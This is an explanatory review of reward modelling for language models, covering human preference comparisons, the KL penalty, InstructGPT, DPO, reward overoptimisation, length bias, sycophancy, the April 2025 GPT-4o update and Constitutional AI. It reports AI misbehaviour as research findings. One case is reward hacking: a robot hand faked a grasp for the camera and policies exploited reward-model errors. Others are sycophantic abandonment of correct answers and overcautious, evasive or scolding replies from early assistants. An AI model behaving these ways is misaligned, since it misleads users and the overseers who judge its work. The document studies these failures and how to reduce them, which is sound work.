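| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | Level for much of the time, but confused by changes of background |

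To see how much human error mattered, the team repeated the first two experiments with a program in place of people. The program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. For the robots, human comparisons were usually 50% to 100% as useful as the program's. With 1,400 comparisons from the program, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward itself. In Atari, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider but never matched it on Breakout and Space Invaders. With human judgments, the agent couldn't finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

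Training on human judgments sometimes works better than training on the true reward. In Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the reward for doing so. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

Training the backflip with human feedback took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same movement, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. The same post describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The reward model had learned from what the evaluators could see, so the researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines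 that made depth easier to judge.

The versions of Christiano and colleagues' paper give different figures for the share of the agents' behaviour that people judged. The preprint and the conference proceedings give less than 1 per cent, but the abstract on the conference website gives about 0.1 per cent. The details in the paper support the higher figure. For an Atari game, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover 275,000 of the 50 million training steps, or 0.55 per cent. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips last 45 minutes, about 1 per cent of the 70 hours of simulated experience that OpenAI reports. The 0.1 per cent figure may come from the paper's rough estimate that a reward model cuts the human interaction needed by a factor of 1,000.

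At those rates, the computing for an Atari game cost about $25 and the labelling about $36 at the American minimum wage. The team concluded that using even fewer labels would bring diminishing returns, because labelling was no longer much more expensive than computing.

The continuous loop was essential on many tasks. When the team instead collected all the comparisons at the start and trained against a fixed reward model, the policy performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. As the policy improved, it reached situations those clips had not shown, and no new comparisons corrected the reward model's predictions there.

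The results with human judgments are less certain than those with the program because they come from a single run per task. For the three new behaviours, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the outcome by watching it. The basic method is still in use. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare clips of movement, a network predicts a reward for each step, and the Bradley-Terry model links the predicted rewards to people's choices. The main addition is that people also label the reason for each choice, and the network learns to predict that reason.

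### From clips to summaries

People can compare two texts written by a language model as well as they can compare two clips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights. Labellers read the beginning of a passage and picked the best of four continuations, so they could judge more answers for each beginning they read. With 5,000 such choices, the model learned to continue stories in a more cheerful or a more descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to those of the model without this training 86 per cent of the time.

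The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers": they copied whole sentences from the text and skipped irrelevant openings. Labellers liked the results, even compared with summaries written by people. But their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. Some labellers seem to have treated copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate, and the reward model learned this shortcut from their choices.

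Stiennon and colleagues therefore put more work into the labelling. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices, which matched the researchers' own 77 per cent of the time. The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The team sent the labellers large batches of summary pairs and retrained the models between batches, rather than labelling and training continuously.

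The team built the reward model from a language model that had already learned to write summaries by imitation, adding a layer that outputs a single number. The input is a post and a summary, and the output is the summary's score. Starting from a language model matters because scoring a summary requires understanding the text. Training minimises the loss of the Bradley-Terry model. Because only differences between scores matter, the team then shifted all the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

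They also tested the reward model on edited summaries. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the larger model, with 6.7 billion weights, scored the edited version higher 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1 per cent). When the team reversed who did what in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2 per cent of the time. The model was biased towards longer summaries. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, whereas people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

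Training on this reward worked better than making the model bigger. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-weight policy's summaries to the human references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation model ten times its size. Some of the benefit came from writing longer summaries. After the team corrected for length, the preference for its models over the references fell by about 5 percentage points, to about 65 per cent for the 6.7-billion-weight policy. That policy also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had trained only on Reddit posts. Labelling took thousands of hours, and the reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors.

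### The objective and its KL penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues did not train the policy on the reward model's score alone. They subtracted a charge for drifting from the starting point, and most later work uses the same objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

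The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts $x$ from a dataset $\mathcal D$ and over the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes to them. The first term in the brackets, $r_\phi(x,y)$, is the reward model's score for the answer, and $\phi$ is the reward model's weights. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The fraction is the policy's probability of writing this answer divided by the reference policy's. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the reference policy. It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that stood for a person's reliability in the formula of Jeon and colleagues.

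Suppose the policy is now eight times as likely as the reference to write a certain answer. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.21, and the change is worthwhile only if it improves the score enough to outweigh this. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over everything the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference, which is why the penalty is called the *KL penalty*. The divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

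The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula takes the reference policy and gives more weight to answers with higher rewards. Suppose the reference policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the better answer 73 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88 per cent of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ almost always. No program can use the formula directly to write answers, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Reinforcement learning searches for the solution by trial and error instead, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small.

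The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and encourages it to vary its answers instead of giving every user the same high-scoring one. In the story experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, it was also part of the task, since labellers judged the style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. But the penalty only slows the policy's drift into text that the reward model scores wrongly. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty, their summaries first got better and then worse, even as the predicted reward kept rising.

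### InstructGPT

The summary experiments trained a policy for one kind of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to almost anything a user might ask of GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT, and about 40 contractors did the labelling.

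The training had three steps, each with its own prompts. First, GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts using only the reward model's scores, so this step needed no human labels.

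Ranking produces comparisons quickly. A labeller who ranks four answers has compared six pairs, and one who ranks nine has compared 36, so the 33,000 prompts give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from one ranking are not independent, since the same answer appears in several of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model *overfitted*, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely and judged new ones less accurately. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which also saved computing because the network had to process each answer only once.

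The reward model had 6 billion weights, while the largest policy had 175 billion. The team found that training a reward model that large could be unstable. The smaller model predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by labellers who had contributed to its training data and 69.6 per cent of those made by labellers who had not. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, so there wasn't much room for better predictions.

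In 85 per cent of comparisons, labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. They still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

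These comparisons with GPT-3 combine the effects of imitation and the reward model. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-weight model trained only by imitation in about 73 per cent of cases, a comparison that is more informative about the reward model. Because the same contractors supplied the training data and judged the results, the model might have learned their personal tastes. The team therefore hired other labellers who had contributed no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Both groups came from the same labelling companies, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of a particular set of people, not human values in general.

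Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit this, the team added a third term to the objective, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log \pi_\theta(x)]$. It rewards the policy for still giving high probability to text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma$ sets how much this counts. The term greatly reduced these declines, and labellers liked the answers as much as before.

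### Direct preference optimisation

The method used for InstructGPT requires a separate reward model and a policy that keeps writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can do without both. Their method, known as DPO, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

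Any policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and its probabilities reveal that reward except for the term with $Z(x)$. This term depends only on the prompt. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the remaining part into the ordinary loss for a reward model gives

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,d_{\text{chosen}}-\beta\,d_{\text{rejected}}\big),\qquad d=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

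averaged over all comparisons. The logarithm $d$ shows how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and the loss uses its value for the answer that the person chose and for the one that the person rejected. Everything in this formula is easy to compute, and the only weights to adjust are those of the policy.

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference in the brackets is $0.5\log 4 \approx 0.69$. The policy now implies that people choose the preferred answer two times out of three, and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round have the strongest influence on the next update. The researchers found that the language model could degenerate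 without this weighting.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO with models of up to 6 billion weights, including on the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The language model GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the DPO summaries to reference summaries written by people about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a policy trained with a reward model and PPO. People preferred the DPO summaries to the PPO summaries 58 per cent of the time. DPO also did better than PPO on news articles, which neither policy had trained on, although GPT-4 preferred the human-written references to both.

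*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's appeal to its simplicity and more stable training. However, the policy learns only from pairs that someone has already labelled. A separate reward model can score answers to new prompts, as it did for the 31,000 prompts in the last step of InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues also left open how DPO would work for much larger models.

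### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use reward models mainly for work that a program can't check. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, showed how much a model can learn from program checks alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the rule-based rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, such as checks of the final answer, its format and the output of code, as remarkably effective.

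*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, separates tasks that have a verifiable reward from tasks that don't. Programs check logic, code and whether the model followed its instructions, and a separate model checks answers in science and mathematics. For the remaining tasks, StepFun uses a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons in words before it gives a verdict. It compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer and outputs its confidence that the new answer is better. StepFun trained it on pairs of answers, using almost the same loss function as for an ordinary reward model.

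Generative reward models thus change the form of the supervisor more than the source of its knowledge. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds of reward model on the same 40,500 labelled preferences. The generative kind adds a critique that can weigh different criteria for different prompts, such as favouring a program's logic over its comments. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points to a weakness in the usual training, which rewards the model when its verdict matches the human label. A model can reach the right verdict through a bad critique, just as it can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty steps.

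Many systems combine several supervisors. For its general training, *GLM-5* (2026), from Zhipu AI, mixes rules, reward models that score finished answers and generative reward models, so that each can offset the others' weaknesses. Zhipu also adds answers written by skilled people, because training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, an AI judge with a five-part rubric provides 90% of the reward and a program provides the other 10%. The program's share is meant to limit *reward hacking*, in which a policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

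These reports describe what the companies built but seldom isolate how much the reward model contributed. They also contain little about practice at American laboratories. Work from 2017 to 2022 judged reward models largely by how often they predicted human choices, but one of these reports, *AgentOmnia* (2026), on training models to carry out tasks with software tools, argues that such accuracy is not enough for choosing a reward model. A good average can hide the errors that matter most once a policy starts training against the reward model.

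## What happens when a learned supervisor is optimised too hard

Rare errors in a reward model matter during training because the policy learns to produce higher-scoring answers, so answers that the reward model overrates become more common.

Random errors do much less harm than consistent ones. If a reward model adds a fresh random error each time it scores an answer, an answer that gains an undeserved point once may lose a point the next time, so the errors roughly cancel over thousands of attempts. Training is slower but still moves towards better answers. Suppose instead that the reward model gives two undeserved points to any answer that ends by complimenting the user, and that the reference policy ends one answer in 500 that way. This error recurs every time, so each training step makes such endings more common.

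The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so weakening the penalty can greatly increase the effect of an error in the reward model. With the same reward model, and answers that otherwise earn equal rewards, $\beta = 1$ raises the share of complimentary endings from 0.2 to about 1.5 per cent, while a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.25$ raises it to about 86 per cent.

*Overoptimisation* is training past the point where a higher score from the learned supervisor stops meaning a better result. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

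### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracking a policy's true quality through training would require a great many human judgments at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-weight reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" judge in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a policy against each small model and used the gold judge to measure the true quality of the answers.

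They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and separately using *best-of-n sampling*. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, and a larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising.

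The researchers described these curves in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n they calculated the divergence as $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which later theory treats as an upper bound, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). The fitted curves for the gold score are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

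The score starts at zero. $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement as $d$ grows. Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.

If, for example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where its slope, $\alpha - 2\beta d$, is zero. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers.

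| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 answers therefore gives no better result than choosing from six. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d \approx 2.7$, where the score is about 1.36. At twice that distance the score is still 0.83, whereas the best-of-n score falls to zero at twice its peak distance.

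Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that they chose it after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped a great deal. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost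 the same KL divergence. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

Part of the result follows from ordinary statistics. Suppose the reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$ that stays the same on every reading. If both follow bell curves with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $c$ is

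$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better than a typical answer. The policy improves by less than its score suggests, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so this effect cannot explain why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even where extra length no longer helps.

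The gold judge is itself a model, however. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 sampling chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 chose an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, in line with the general pattern. But best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the difference between the labels and what people really want.

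### When to stop

In this experiment, the KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like *early stopping*, which ends training before the gold score falls. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, the designer has to know where the gold score peaks, and the reward model's score doesn't reveal this because it keeps rising past that point.

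Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula fitted well, although a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which true quality has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger. Under those conditions, if quality rises and then starts to fall, more optimisation will not make it rise again, so a designer can stop there.

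Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how far to go with a given amount of data. Their theory treats the quality of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. A set of $M$ comparisons contains information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ such draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

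$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, drifting further risks overoptimisation without raising the achievable gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the limit by only 41 per cent.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-weight reward model as the gold judge, smaller models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They report that the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. The test shares the main weakness of the 2022 experiment, because a model again took the place of people.

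In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic looked for overoptimisation without collecting more human comparisons. They split their existing comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust. A designer could stop training when the scores separate, but this check can miss errors that both reward models share.

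In the same experiments, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. Bai and colleagues explain that when changes to the policy are small, doubling the change doubles the reward gain but quadruples the divergence. This relation describes the reward model's score, so it doesn't conflict with the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. The KL penalty had almost no effect in these runs. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1, and the team thought it might be unnecessary.

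### Collecting fresh judgments

A reward model is least reliable on answers better than those in its training data. Bai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons.

The resulting policies did better, but they also had more data and better training settings. To separate these effects, the team tested two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came entirely from the earliest model, and the other came in equal parts from that model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

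Weekly retraining has limits too. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse. Judging also became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted 74 per cent of choices between the earliest answers but only 67 per cent between the newest. Even after retraining, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies did not match the reward model's predictions.

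One failure came from how the team collected its data. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, they picked the *more* harmful of two, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but seldom what a thoughtful answer to a harmful request looks like. Some early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training had optimised these policies too hard for harmlessness while they still had much to learn about helpfulness. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

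Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the training into $k$ rounds, with retraining in each, would raise the final score by $\beta d \log k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in every round and the distances added up. The gain can't keep growing with $k$, because more rounds mean a shorter distance in each and the formula fails at very short distances. In simulations with a gold judge, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and that the gains began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was safest, but it limited how far the policy could improve.

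Another remedy is to score answers cautiously. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of their ensemble, but a designer can use the lowest prediction instead. If only one of three networks has learned to reward compliments, using the lowest prediction removes that reward. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced the harm from overoptimisation. But networks trained on the same comparisons are likely to share some errors, and an ensemble doesn't protect against errors that all its members make.

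### A preference for length

Fresh comparisons and ensembles can correct a reward model that predicts people's choices badly, but they don't help when the model predicts those choices well and people are choosing for the wrong reasons.

Length is the simplest case. A longer answer often contains more useful information, so people have some reason to prefer it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects evidence on such biases, reports that longer answers are over-represented among preferred answers in comparison datasets. A reward model trained on this data can learn to reward length itself, and adding words is much easier for a policy than adding information.

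*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that the effect is still large. Standard training against a reward model doubled the average length of answers from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a test of chat quality. With a method that rescales the reward to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens and the model's score on the test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so most of the extra length was unnecessary.

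Other corrections have had side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two that weakened the link between length and reward but made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics, where long and short answers can be equally correct, and found that some of the best recent ones now penalise length. Reward models usually rely on several features that correlate with quality, so *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one can lead the policy to exploit another.

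### A preference for agreement

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more if the user said they liked it and criticised it more if the user said they disliked it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

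To find out whether human judgments encourage models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or friendlier, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had preferred. The statistical model was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

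The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096, so ordinary ones would probably persuade people less often.

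Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. With best-of-n sampling, two of the three kinds measured became less common, though a version of the reward model prompted to value truth gave better results. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before this training began, so human comparisons could not have been its only source.

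Two recent studies tested open models after each stage of training to find where sycophancy starts. One of them, *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), used three tests on three families of models. After imitation training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent on a test of agreement with users' opinions, came in a stage that used verifiable rewards.

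Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 models from five lineages. Models that had not yet had any assistant training seldom dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every model that had been trained this way dropped correct answers. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues found that models without assistant training gave up correct answers in 59 to 78 per cent of cases. Models at this stage often fail to follow a conversation, so the result may depend heavily on how researchers pose the objection and which replies they discard.

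These studies weaken the claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They don't show that a learned reward is safe to optimise, because the models in Yang and colleagues' study learned from fixed sets of preferences with DPO or a related method, rather than being trained to score highly on a separate reward model. People or other models also wrote the answers used for imitation, and those answers may have contained the same bias towards agreement.

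### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to placing too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in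 check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

Before the release, automatic tests of the new model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI chose to trust the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

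The user trial was poorly suited to finding this problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a reward. A model that learns to please people in the moment should do well on both the reward and the trial. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because they had a separate judge. Here, the closest equivalent was the group of expert testers.

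Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it used feedback, add tests for sycophancy and have volunteers try some new models before release. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

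## Language models as judges working from principles and rubrics

A reward model learns an unwritten standard from thousands of separate choices. If it turns out to reward flattery or length, the developer has to collect different choices and train it again. A developer can instead describe a good answer in ordinary language and have a language model, the *AI judge*, apply the description to every attempt. People then spend their time writing the description and checking whether the judge follows it.

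### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often dodged sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had favored evasive ones. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced all the human labels about harm with short written principles, called a *constitution*. The method has two stages, with 16 principles for each.

The first stage produces better answers for a model to imitate. It starts with a model that has learned from human feedback to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Suppose a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then instructs the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and the model writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The program instructs it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the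 model now advises against the idea. The program runs this cycle four times per prompt, basing its instructions on a randomly drawn principle each time. A fresh language model then learns to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. Many critiques were inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models did nearly as well when asked to revise without writing a critique first. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

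In the second stage, an AI judge compares answers in place of crowdworkers. The new model writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harm. The judge receives the conversation, the answers labelled A and B, and a randomly chosen principle, such as one asking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. It outputs a probability for each label. If it gives 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and the rest to other words, the program rescales the first two to 0.75 and 0.25.

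These probabilities replace the 1 and 0 that represented a person's choice in the reward model's loss. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, whereas a target of 1 keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the probabilities than by recording the judge's preferred response as the winner. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The reinforcement learning was then the same as with human labels.

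The team also tried having the judge reason in words before choosing. On 438 test comparisons, this made larger judges considerably more accurate, and the trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would rival reward models trained on human labels. But a judge that has just argued for A usually gives A a probability near 100 per cent, even if the answers are close in quality. The team therefore kept every probability between 40 and 60 per cent, which limited the target score difference between two answers to about 0.4. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

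Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human labels, and it almost never dodged a question. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labelers with a language model. The human labels about harm were collected when the instructions encouraged evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who tested the finished models were told to prefer answers that explained their objections. The assistant trained on AI labels may have scored better partly because its principles, unlike the older human labels, matched the new goal.

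Using written principles has the advantage that researchers can change the goal without collecting new human labels. Policies trained for too long scolded users or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most sensitive answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

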